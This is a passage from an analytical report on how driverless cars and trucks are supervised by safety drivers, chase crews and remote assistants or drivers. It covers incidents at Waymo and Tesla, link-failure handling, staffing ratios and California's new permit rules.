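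At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

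Senator Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or had received old information over a slow connection. The agent's location rules out an overseas connection. Slow video is also an unlikely cause. The stop arms were out before and after the agent answered, so video delayed by a few tenths of a second would still have shown them. The agent may have misread the picture or the question, or the picture may have been poor, but the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

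The car accepted the answer because its software had no firm conclusion to check it against. The software can filter out bad advice well when it has a way to check it. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are active when its software is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the reply. The companies' assurance holds for advice to drive into something the sensors can detect, but is much weaker for questions about what a scene means.

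A safer design would favor waiting, because wrongly passing a bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily loses perhaps a minute. The car had already stopped, so Waymo could have made it wait until the bus moved or a second agent agreed that it could pass. A second agent would help less if both agents were looking at the same unclear picture.

Two earlier safeguards did not prevent this error. In 2025 TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program, including its training, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. Such an audit can show that a company trains its agents properly, but not how often they answer correctly. On December 10, 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo told federal regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after reports of its cars passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo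 vehicle* reported another case in Austin on March 25.

### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla lets remote operators drive a car only as a last resort. According to its letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla said remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field employee.

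By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The details below come from two Electrek articles, *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* and *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, and from Lambert (2026), *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
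|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move off from the side of a street. The operator accelerated, turned left over a curb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator drove straight into a construction barricade. | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The operator was getting the car out of a dead-end road, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. | 2 mph |
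| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator moved forward and touched the SUV. | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. | 1 mph |

In November, the newsletter analysis *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) also counted five such reports. It noted that Tesla had marked the driver as remote in only three of them. In the other two, from July 2025 and January 2026, the remote operator appears only in the written description, so anyone sorting the federal data by driver type would miss them. In all five, Tesla reported that its automated driving system was engaged, although according to the descriptions a person was driving.

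Lambert and Motorhead both worked from Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Their agreement is good evidence that they counted correctly, but not that Tesla reported every such crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report only if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the damage or injury was serious enough. If a remote operator had been driving for a minute with the system switched off, a crash might not have to be reported.

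The five cases also include only takeovers that ended in a crash, because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report. Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision is therefore true but unsurprising. Five crashes would be 1 percent of takeovers if Tesla's operators had taken control 500 times, and 0.01 percent if they had done so 50,000 times. NHTSA does not collect the number of takeovers or the miles driven, and Tesla has not published the number of takeovers.

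Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. Neither company lets its remote staff drive the cars, so this doesn't show that their staff are more careful. Without remote driving, their cars may wait longer for someone to come and move them.

### Why low speed was not enough

A 10 mph limit shortens the distance a car covers during the delay and makes crashes much less severe. A car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The five crashes caused only one injury, a minor one in July 2025, probably to the safety monitor, since no passengers were aboard.

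But the speed limit doesn't improve the operator's view. At 0.4 mph, the car in Dallas would have moved about 5 centimeters during a 300-millisecond delay, and less than 25 centimeters if the operator also took a second to react. Latency might explain the contact if the gap was only a few centimeters, but the operator might also have misjudged the gap. Camera pictures are flat, they may not cover the car's corners, and a wide-angle lens makes nearby objects look farther away.

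In the July crash, the operator drove over a curb and then into a fence. At 8 mph, a car travels about 1 meter in 300 milliseconds, so delay alone is a poor explanation for leaving the road, although it might have left too little time to stop after hitting the curb. In Houston, the operator could not see the stump or feel the ground change when the car left the road. A driver in the car would have noticed the slope and could have got out to look.

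The operators also took over in difficult places. In at least four of the five cases, the software had already stopped the car or been unable to continue, so the operators had to deal with narrow gaps, dead ends and blocked roads. A fair comparison would be with ordinary drivers in the same spots, where scraped fenders are common.

A Tesla employee was in the car during the first two crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the safety monitor was behind the wheel in both. That is doubtful for July 2025, because Tesla's Austin monitors normally rode in the passenger seat then, and someone behind the wheel could have driven the car away. A monitor in the passenger seat would have had little time to act, since a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches 8 mph in 1.8 seconds, after about 3 meters. The monitor may also have assumed that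 the operator could see the fence.

Tesla described a "safety envelope" for remote control, with limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection and the car's condition. It did not mention automatic braking for obstacles. At 1 or 2 mph, working sensors could stop a car within a few centimeters of a dumpster. But leaving that braking fully active could keep the operator from moving the car at all, because the car may have stopped after judging the gap too narrow. One compromise would be to let the operator move the car half a meter at a time and have it stop and refresh the picture after each step.

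Waymo gives its staff much less control. Its tool for getting a stopped car out of a travel lane moves the car at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, and is meant for reaching the shoulder of a high-speed road. Getting a car out of traffic there is clearly worth risking a scrape. Tesla's crashes happened on residential streets, in an alley and at roadworks, where waiting was usually less dangerous. When an empty car is stuck at a dead end and blocking nobody, sending an employee to collect it is safer than driving it remotely.

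### Starting with a remote driver

Some companies put a remote driver in control from the start. Vay, founded in Berlin, rents out electric cars and opened a commercial service in Las Vegas in January 2024. A remote driver at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and screens drives the empty car to the customer. The customer then drives it normally, and a remote driver takes it away at the end of the rental. Germany has had an ordinance allowing remote driving on public roads since December 2025.

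Most robotaxi companies build the automation first and then remove the people who supervise it, but Vay takes the driver out of the car first and plans to add automation gradually. Its remote drivers might at first get help with braking and staying in the lane, then supervise the car while it drives itself on easy roads, and eventually only give it guidance in situations it can't handle alone.

Launching this way lets the company earn money before its automation works. It also learns where the mobile network is weak, how other drivers react to an empty driver's seat and how to recover a stranded car. Labor costs are lower than a taxi's because customers do most of the driving. If each rental needs 13 minutes of remote driving, one person can serve four rentals an hour. The car is also usually empty while someone drives it remotely, so a mistake endangers fewer people.

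But miles driven remotely are not evidence that the automation is safe, because a person drove them. The company still has to collect that evidence when the software takes over. Its remote drivers then switch from driving to watching, which people do worse, and they have to watch through a delayed link, without a safety driver's direct view. Such a company would do better to put safety drivers back in its cars while it tests the automation, even though its service already runs without them.

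### When the link fails

If the link fails while a remote assistant is answering a question, the automated driving system is still driving the car. Several companies described what happens next in their letters to the senator. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Nuro said only that a vehicle comes to a safe state after a total loss of connection.

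A car under remote supervision can do the same, but it has lost the person watching for its mistakes. It should therefore stop soon, unless the company already has enough evidence to let it drive unsupervised.

A lost connection is hardest to handle in remote driving, because the car loses its only driver. A car at 30 mph that waits half a second before treating the link as lost, then brakes gently at 3 m/s², travels about 37 meters with nobody driving. If it continues straight from the start of a bend with a 100-meter radius, it ends up nearly 7 meters off its path, in the opposite lane or off the road. Holding the wheel at its last angle works better in a steady curve, but steers the car off its path where the curve ends. The car therefore needs enough automation to follow its lane and brake for obstacles, even if a person does all the ordinary driving.

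Under the same rule, a car at Tesla's 10 mph limit would stop in less than 6 meters, and a car at 2 mph in about 60 centimeters. These short stopping distances are the strongest argument for the low speed. Tesla told the senator that a car verifies its connection before accepting commands, but did not explain what the car does if the connection drops while an operator is driving.

A remotely driven vehicle should handle a failing link in this order:

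1. Check the age of the video as well as the commands. The command link can work perfectly while the driver looks at a frozen picture.
2. Slow down as the delay grows, before the link fails completely. To keep the distance covered during the delay under 1 meter, a car can go about 7 mph at 300 milliseconds but less than 4 mph at 600.
3. Stop along a path that the vehicle's own sensors can check, out of traffic if possible, with its hazard lights on.
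4. Discard any command that arrives late. An outdated command caused TuSimple's crash in Tucson. May Mobility says that its system blocks expired commands.
5. Stay stopped when the link returns, until a person has checked a fresh picture and deliberately restarted the vehicle.

A second modem on another mobile network reduces the number of failures, but both networks can fail at once. They may share a tower, a cable or a power supply, and crowds at a concert can overload both. If each network were down 0.1 percent of the time and the two failed independently, both would be down for one second in a million, but these shared causes make the actual figure higher.

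An outage at a remote center affects every car connected to it at once. Waymo has four centers, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and automatically moves work from one to another. A company with a single center needs to know how many of its cars could stop at the same time, where they would be, and how many people it could send to move them.

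## Comparing the configurations on the same hazards

No supervision configuration is best for every hazard. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car gives the supervisor about two seconds, a slow drift toward a closed lane gives about five, and a car stopped in a live lane can stay there for many minutes. The speeds, distances and delays in these comparisons are illustrative, so a company should replace them with its own measurements.

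### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car is traveling at 25 mph, or 11.2 meters per second, and its software has missed a pedestrian. The distance the car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 9 meters. A safety driver's reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 17 meters, for a total of about 26. A remote supervisor with the same reaction time needs about 29 meters because the link adds a delay of 0.3 seconds.

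| Supervisor | Total delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | 1.5 s | 26 m |
| Passenger seat, button brakes hard | 1.5 s | 26 m |
| Passenger seat, button brakes gently at 3 m/s² | 1.5 s | 38 m |
| Chase vehicle with a radio stop, pedestrian in view | 1.6 s | 27 m |
| Remote supervisor or remote driver | 1.8 s | 29 m |
| Driver's seat, after looking away for 2 seconds | 3.5 s | 48 m |
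| Remote supervisor, after looking away for 2 seconds | 3.8 s | 51 m |

The remote link's delay changes the outcome only if the pedestrian appears between 26 and 29 meters ahead. At shorter distances neither supervisor can prevent the collision, and at longer ones both can. Looking away for two seconds changes the outcome over a wider range, from 26 to 48 meters. An attentive remote driver therefore does better than a distracted safety driver in the car, although staying attentive may be harder at a desk.

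A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor brakes as soon as they see the pedestrian, without waiting to find out whether the software will. With a pedestrian 30 meters ahead, software that brakes gently would not start slowing the car for about 0.8 seconds, and the car would travel another 9 meters while the supervisor waited.

The formula also uses the same braking rate for a remote driver as for someone in the car. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reported that 57.9 percent of the remote drivers it surveyed found braking challenging, more than any other task. One had trouble judging how fast the car was slowing, while drivers with more than 3,000 kilometers of experience said braking had become second nature. They were describing ordinary stops, such as at red lights. But a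 remote driver who brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 7 needs 33 meters to stop, so hesitant braking can add as much distance as the link does.

In theory, a chase crew with a radio stop does almost as well as a safety driver, but only if the crew can see the pedestrian. When the chase car follows two seconds behind at 25 mph, the robotaxi blocks the crew's view of a strip nearly 5 meters wide 30 meters ahead of it, which extends about 1.5 meters on each side of the robotaxi's path. Someone who steps out between parked cars a meter from that path is inside the strip from the start. The crew can't react unless they glimpse the person through the robotaxi's windows or have its camera feed. The blocked view can matter more than the radio delay or even a two-second look away.

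### A slow drift toward a closed lane

Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 45 mph, one meter from the cones around a closed lane, and drifts toward them at 0.2 meters per second. It will reach them in five seconds. If a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice the drift and another 1.5 to respond, a safety driver starts steering back after 3 seconds, when the car is still 40 centimeters from the cones. If the driver looks away for two seconds just as the drift begins, this does less harm than it would with the pedestrian, because most of that time passes before the drift is noticeable.

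A monitor with a stop button has a narrower margin because the car keeps its heading while it brakes. If the button triggers hard braking, the car stops about 11 centimeters short of the cones, but it is then standing in 45 mph traffic. If the button triggers gentle braking, the car enters the closed lane at about 29 mph.

The chase crew has a much better view of this hazard. From 40 meters back, a sideways movement of 30 centimeters looks nearly as wide as a full moon, and the crew can compare the car's position with the lane markings. A hard stop triggered by radio would work about as well as one triggered from the passenger seat.

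A remote supervisor with a wheel would start to correct the drift after 3.3 seconds, which is soon enough, but steering accurately over the link is harder. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested remote driving over a 5G mobile network and found that the car could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond to a steering command, including the delay in the steering system itself. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph).

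*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people steering a small robot remotely. They first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The reported statistics imply only about ten participants, and a robot is much easier to keep on course than a car at 45 mph. Both results suggest that, at that speed, a remote supervisor should stop or slow the car rather than try to steer it back on course.

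A lead vehicle can't help with the pedestrian, but it may be the most useful configuration here. If its crew reports the closure early enough for the robotaxi to move one lane farther away, the same drift would take about 18 seconds longer to reach the cones. The crew still wouldn't see the drift, so someone else would have to correct it.

### A vehicle stopped in a live lane

Once a vehicle has stopped, the time it takes to clear the lane matters more than anyone's reaction time. In a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour, another ten drivers have to avoid the stopped car every minute.

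A safety driver can pull away within seconds if the car still works. A monitor in the passenger seat has to change seats first, possibly by stepping out into traffic. A chase crew can park behind the car with warning lights on and have someone drive it away within a couple of minutes. This makes a chase car one of the best configurations here, although it did worst with the hidden pedestrian. A scout five miles ahead has to find an exit and turn back.

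A remote driver may be able to move the car in about a minute, but Tesla's five remote-driving crashes show the risk of doing so in a tight space. A remote supervisor with only a stop button can't move the car. When Motional's remote staff can't solve a problem, the company may send nearby field staff, according to its letter to Senator Markey.

Remote assistants can often get a car moving by answering its question, as long as one is free. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation and wait for the reply. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

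Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo said the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic. It knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), tow truck operators said they had towed Waymos for hours.

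The 96 percent figure shows how the stops ended, but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked an intersection for 20 minutes and then drove away would count as a success. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars send fewer of them.

Remote help can also be slow on an ordinary day. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reported that several Zoox robotaxis got stuck near police activity in Las Vegas and took about 10 minutes to free, even with remote assistants helping.

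### People per vehicle

A chase crew could have cleared many of the stopped Waymos sooner, but 829 of the company's cars drove in the blackout area that day. Giving each one a chase car would have taken at least 829 people, or twice that if one person drove and another supervised.

Replacing a safety driver with a chase car takes at least as many people, plus a second vehicle, so it is hard to save money by emptying a truck's cab while a convoy still follows. Transport Topics' *Bot Auto Executes Fully Autonomous Freight Shipment in Texas* gives Bot Auto's own cost estimates of $1.89 a mile with nobody in the cab and $3.78 with a person there. Suppose the company's caravan had two vehicles with two people each, and each person cost $40 an hour. At the truck's average speed, their wages alone would come to more than $2.50 a mile, well above the $1.89 a mile saved by emptying the cab.

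Even without a caravan, the saving may be smaller than in Bot Auto's figures. Transport Topics also cited an industry survey that put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile. Against that average, Bot Auto would save 37 cents a mile.

Supervision looks far cheaper at Waymo, which has about 70 remote assistance agents for 3,000 vehicles, though not all of those vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo reported that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent.

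Even this ratio can't be compared directly with a chase car's, because a chase crew with a stop control watches one vehicle continuously and has to catch errors the software misses, while a remote assistant only answers requests. Working hours also reflect this difference. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, whereas Uber limited its safety drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift after the Tempe crash.

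If Waymo wanted a remote supervisor for every moving car, it would need about 1,600 people on duty at a time instead of 70. It avoids that cost because it has decided that its cars don't need continuous supervision, and it needs separate evidence that this decision is safe. A company whose software isn't ready can't get the same saving by copying Waymo's ratio of staff to cars.

China used to require about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, which argues that Waymo's ratio of 70 people to 1,600 cars shows its software handles the vast majority of situations alone. That conclusion is fair, since 70 people could not be steering all those cars, but the ratio does not measure errors that the software fails to notice.

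How many cars one person can handle also depends on the task. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites research arguing that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time. It therefore separates a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles, from a remote operator, who works with one at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied people guiding vehicles past roadworks and found that they could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. These findings are compatible because a car that has stopped to request help can wait while its operator helps another.

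A problem that affects many cars at once can overwhelm a small team of agents. Suppose each of 1,600 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, which keeps about nine agents busy. If 500 of those cars then each reach a dark traffic light every two minutes and ask for help each time, they need another 83 agents, more than Waymo has on an entire shift.

The 70 agents are also only part of the staff. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study that modeled the cost of robotaxi services using observations, documents and interviews with 27 experts. The study estimated that robotaxis would need 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline workers than traditional taxis. A robotaxi service would therefore still need one frontline worker for every two to four in a traditional taxi service, a much smaller saving than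 the ratio of one agent to 43 cars seems to suggest.

### One supervisor for many cars

A remote supervisor could cover many cars by watching each one only at its riskiest moments. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) estimated how many supervisors this would take at highway merges. They used vehicle counts from California's road sensors for August 1, 2018, to simulate a day's traffic through 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. They ran the simulation with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the vehicles driving themselves.

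In the model, a merging car needed a supervisor if it and a vehicle already on the highway could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The researchers assumed that both might accelerate as hard as possible, so the rule requires supervision more often than necessary. The table gives the results for Los Angeles County with 25 percent of vehicles automated.

| What people supervise | Most supervisors needed at once | Average |
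|---|---|---|
| Every automated car for its whole highway trip | 5,067 | 2,653 |
| Every merge by an automated car | 38 | 10 |
| Risky merges only | 32 | 8.1 |
| Risky merges, with cars that share their plans and make room for each other | 25 | 7.0 |

With cars that cooperate this way, the number of supervisors fell by more than 99 percent in all three counties, compared with one per car. Almost all of the reduction comes from leaving the cars unsupervised between merges. Supervising only the risky merges lowers the Los Angeles peak only from 38 supervisors to 32.

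Those figures describe one past day. To plan for others, Hickert and colleagues used a formula from queueing theory. If an average of *a* cars need supervision at once and *k* supervisors are on duty, the share of cars that find nobody free is:

(*a*^*k* / *k*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*k* / *k*!)

If an average of eight cars need supervision at a time, a team of eight would miss about 24 percent of them. A team of 15 would miss just under 1 percent, and a team of 20 would miss about 1 in 6,000. A supervision service therefore needs many people who are idle most of the time. Hickert and colleagues found that one team for all three counties needs fewer people than three separate teams, because busy moments in one county often coincide with quiet ones in another.

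The formula assumes that cars need help independently of each other. San Francisco's blackout broke that assumption for remote assistance, and a sudden storm could do the same for merges.

The assumption about human response is more doubtful. Hickert and colleagues did not test any supervisors. They chose five seconds partly because a review of 129 studies had found that more than 80 percent of 520 average takeover times were shorter. The other averages, up to a fifth of the total, were five seconds or longer, and some people take longer than the average in their study. The researchers also noted that Cruise answered 98 percent of remote assistance sessions within three seconds, but answering a request is quicker than understanding a highway merge and preventing a crash.

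In practice the supervisor would often have more than five seconds, because vehicles seldom accelerate as hard as the model allows. But the model leaves out breaks and pauses between tasks. A supervisor might finish one merge and immediately have to understand another, on a different highway, over a delayed link.

Software supervised this way still has to drive safely whenever nobody is watching. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), an earlier theoretical study of the same idea, therefore goes too far in concluding that such supervision could achieve human-level safety without any guarantee of how well the software performs. The 2024 model assumes that the software can keep its lane, so nobody would be supervising if the car drifted toward a closed lane away from a merge. If a pedestrian steps out without warning, there aren't five seconds to call someone.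 The approach suits hazards whose locations a company knows in advance, such as merges or railroad crossings.

### The trade-offs

The table's ratings assume an attentive supervisor and a vehicle with ordinary controls. "Good" always means favorable, so a good rating for staff risk means low risk. The last column rates how closely a test resembles service without supervision. A safety driver scores badly there because, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained, the outcome after a takeover may differ from what would have happened with nobody aboard.

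| Configuration | Reaction time | Control authority | Recovery of a stopped vehicle | Risk to staff | Cost | Resemblance to unsupervised service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Good: direct view and no link | Good: full controls | Good: can drive away in seconds | Fair: aboard in any crash | Poor: at least one person per vehicle | Poor: the driver can correct any error |
| Passenger seat | Good: direct view and no link | Poor: usually stop only | Fair: must change seats first | Fair: aboard, and may step into traffic | Poor: one person per vehicle | Fair: empty driver's seat, but help aboard |
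| Rear seat or sleeper cab | Poor: limited view ahead | Poor: none, or stop only | Fair: must reach the driver's seat | Fair: aboard in any crash | Poor: one person per vehicle | Good: the person can rarely affect the driving |
| Lead vehicle | Poor: cannot watch the vehicle closely | Poor: advice only | Poor: must turn back | Fair: extra staff on the road | Poor: a crew and a second vehicle | Fair: the system drives, but on a scouted route |
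| Chase vehicle | Poor: the vehicle ahead can hide the hazard | Poor: usually stop at most | Good: the crew is already there | Poor: follows closely and works beside traffic | Poor: usually two people and a second vehicle | Fair: empty vehicle, but a trained driver behind it |
| Remote supervision | Fair: the link adds a delay | Fair: from a stop button to a wheel | Fair: depends on the controls | Good: works at a desk | Poor: one person per moving vehicle, unless evidence supports fewer | Good: no staff on the road, though someone can intervene |
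| Remote driving | Fair: the link adds a delay | Fair: full controls, but delayed | Fair: can move it slowly if the link works | Good: works at a desk | Poor: one person per vehicle being driven | Poor: a person does the driving |

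## What the law requires at each stage

The law may require a person in a particular seat, even when a different arrangement would suit a company's test better. In the United States, each state decides what a company must do before it removes the driver, while federal agencies collect crash reports and regulate interstate trucks. Most of these rules are precise about the driver's seat but vague about supervisors anywhere else.

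### California's three permits

California's rules are the most demanding of the American ones covered here. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a new set on April 28, 2026, which it summarizes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy vehicles, which means running them outside a testing program. The table combines the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

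| Permit | Driver's seat | Road miles needed first, cars | Road miles needed first, heavy trucks | Passenger fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver who supervises | None, but tests under controlled conditions | None, but tests under controlled conditions | Banned |
| Testing without a driver | May be empty | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Banned |
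| Deployment without a driver | May be empty | Another 50,000 under the driverless testing permit | Another 500,000 under the driverless testing permit, at least 100,000 of them in California | Allowed by the DMV, but robotaxis face separate rules |

The mileage requirement is modest for cars. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day in autonomous mode would reach 50,000 miles in 50 days. Ten trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would take 100 days to reach the 500,000 miles required of them. Either total should expose frequent errors but may easily miss rare ones, so the DMV also asks for a safety case and can consult outside experts about it.

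A robotaxi company also answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. A DMV deployment permit therefore isn't enough on its own to let a company sell rides.

Heavy trucks are new to this system because California previously barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August. These must be permits to test with a driver, because a company needs at least 100,000 supervised miles in California before it can apply for the next permit. Days before the permits were issued, the Teamsters union sued to overturn the truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless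 truck rules*).

### What counts as a driver in the seat

Under the testing rules, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately. If nobody aboard fits that description, the company needs the driverless permit.

To copy its original Austin arrangement in California, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, Tesla would need the same permit as for an empty car. A company may still want a monitor aboard for its first driverless trips, but having one doesn't reduce the miles the company must drive beforehand.

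Someone behind the wheel may not fit the description either, because California's rules require a person "tasked with supervising the autonomous vehicle". Aurora said that the observers in its Texas trucks had no such task, even when they sat in the driver's seat. Read literally, the rules would require Aurora to have a driverless permit to run its trucks that way in California. The company could not call the person an observer and also count the miles as supervised testing.

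The rules define the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the driving task. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals has no such position, so its maker has to build up the supervised miles in other vehicles, as Zoox does with its Highlanders.

The DMV's requirements for test drivers deal mainly with selection and training. A driver must have held a license for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and must have no impaired-driving conviction in the past ten years. Training must include practice at recovering from hazardous situations. These requirements are sensible, but they would not have addressed the main problem in Uber's Tempe crash, where a trained operator stopped watching the road.

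The sections on test drivers do not require a camera pointed at the driver or a second crew member. They also do not limit shift length for car test drivers, although truck test drivers must follow the usual limits on driving hours. A company could therefore meet the legal minimum and still repeat most of Uber's mistakes in supervising its drivers.

### When the law puts the driver back

A company with a driverless testing permit needs the DMV's approval to add a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, to extend its hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. Before applying, it must drive 25,000 miles with test drivers throughout the area and conditions in which it wants to operate. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 250,000 miles, including 50,000 in California.

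If Aurora had been testing without drivers in California when it switched from PACCAR's trucks to International's in July 2026, this requirement would have forced it to put people back behind the wheel for the new model, even if its software had barely changed. That is slow but reasonable, because the same software can drive differently in a different vehicle.

Under certain conditions, the DMV can also order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its vehicles. It can instead limit the fleet, the hours or the roads, and it can act immediately if testing poses an imminent hazard. A company should keep enough trained safety drivers to restart supervised testing, since it may not get to choose when it needs them.

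### A link is required, but not a watcher

Before testing without a driver, a company must certify that its vehicles have a communication link for getting remote help. It must continuously monitor each vehicle's status and the link, using a redundant network. It must also describe what a vehicle does if the link fails and who handles a vehicle that has stopped.

This does not require remote supervision, because software can monitor whether a car's sensors and connection are working without anyone watching how the car drives. The rules name remote drivers, remote assistants, customer support and dispatchers, but they have no category for someone who watches a car continuously and must correct its mistakes. Waymo's remote assistance fits the rules well.

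California sets a higher standard for remote drivers than for remote assistants:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Driver's license | Valid for the past three years, with a clean enough record | Valid |
| Training | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess and reduce the risk | No separate requirement |
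| Heavy trucks | Must follow limits on driving hours | No separate limit |

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the DMV originally proposed permits for both groups. The final rules require assistants only to have a valid driver's license and do not specify which country must issue it, so a Philippine license appears to be enough. This lower standard is hard to justify when assistants handle questions like the one about the school bus in Austin, where a one-word answer led the car to break the law.

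Both kinds of staff must be able to make a vehicle stop in its path and stay there. Since July 1, 2026, a company seeking or renewing a driverless testing permit for cars has also had to certify that trained staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to sending the order, so a stuck car could take much longer to leave.

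The safety case must include the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and its remote assistants, and the tests showing that operations can cope with those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey neither figure. If they apply to run vehicles without drivers in California, they will have to give both to the DMV, though the public might not see them.

California requires a company to explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but doesn't set the number. China required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. A fixed ratio is easy to verify, but it can require more operators than good software needs and too few for a blackout. California's approach can adapt to both situations, provided the DMV checks the company's reasoning.

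One of the new reporting requirements leaves out some long stops. Companies testing without drivers must report every month on "vehicle immobilizations", which are stops in an active lane that end only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it, on site or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops during San Francisco's blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The DMV would learn more about how driverless cars affect traffic if it also collected the length of every stop in an active lane.

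### Is a chase crew remote?

California's definitions do not mention chase vehicles but may cover the people in them. A remote driver is anyone outside the driver's seat who performs part of the driving task, including braking, in real time. A remote assistant can give advice or alert the system that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition.

The legal status of a chase crew may therefore depend on how its stop button works. If the button tells the vehicle's software to pull over, the person pressing it looks like a remote assistant. If it applies the brakes directly, that person looks like a remote driver and would need a permit. The direct brake is the safer design, but it may involve more paperwork. The same distinction would apply to a safety monitor in the passenger seat. A company should ask the DMV before it designs either control.

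Other definitions set the boundary differently. Shi and colleagues compared several, including one from a working group on teleoperation research and one in BSI Flex 1887, a document from Britain's standards body. The table applies the location part of each definition to a person who can steer or brake the vehicle.

| Where the person is | SAE J3016 | California | BSI Flex 1887 | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
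| Passenger seat, with separate controls | Remote driver | Remote driver | Not remote | Not remote |
| Chase vehicle | Remote driver | Remote driver | Remote driver | Not remote, if the crew can see the vehicle directly |
| Desk in an office | Remote driver | Remote driver | Remote driver | Remote driver |

The working group's definition is the most useful for judging safety, because a person who sees the vehicle directly can notice a problem without relying on a video link. California's is more useful for enforcement, because an inspector can easily check whether someone is in the driver's seat.

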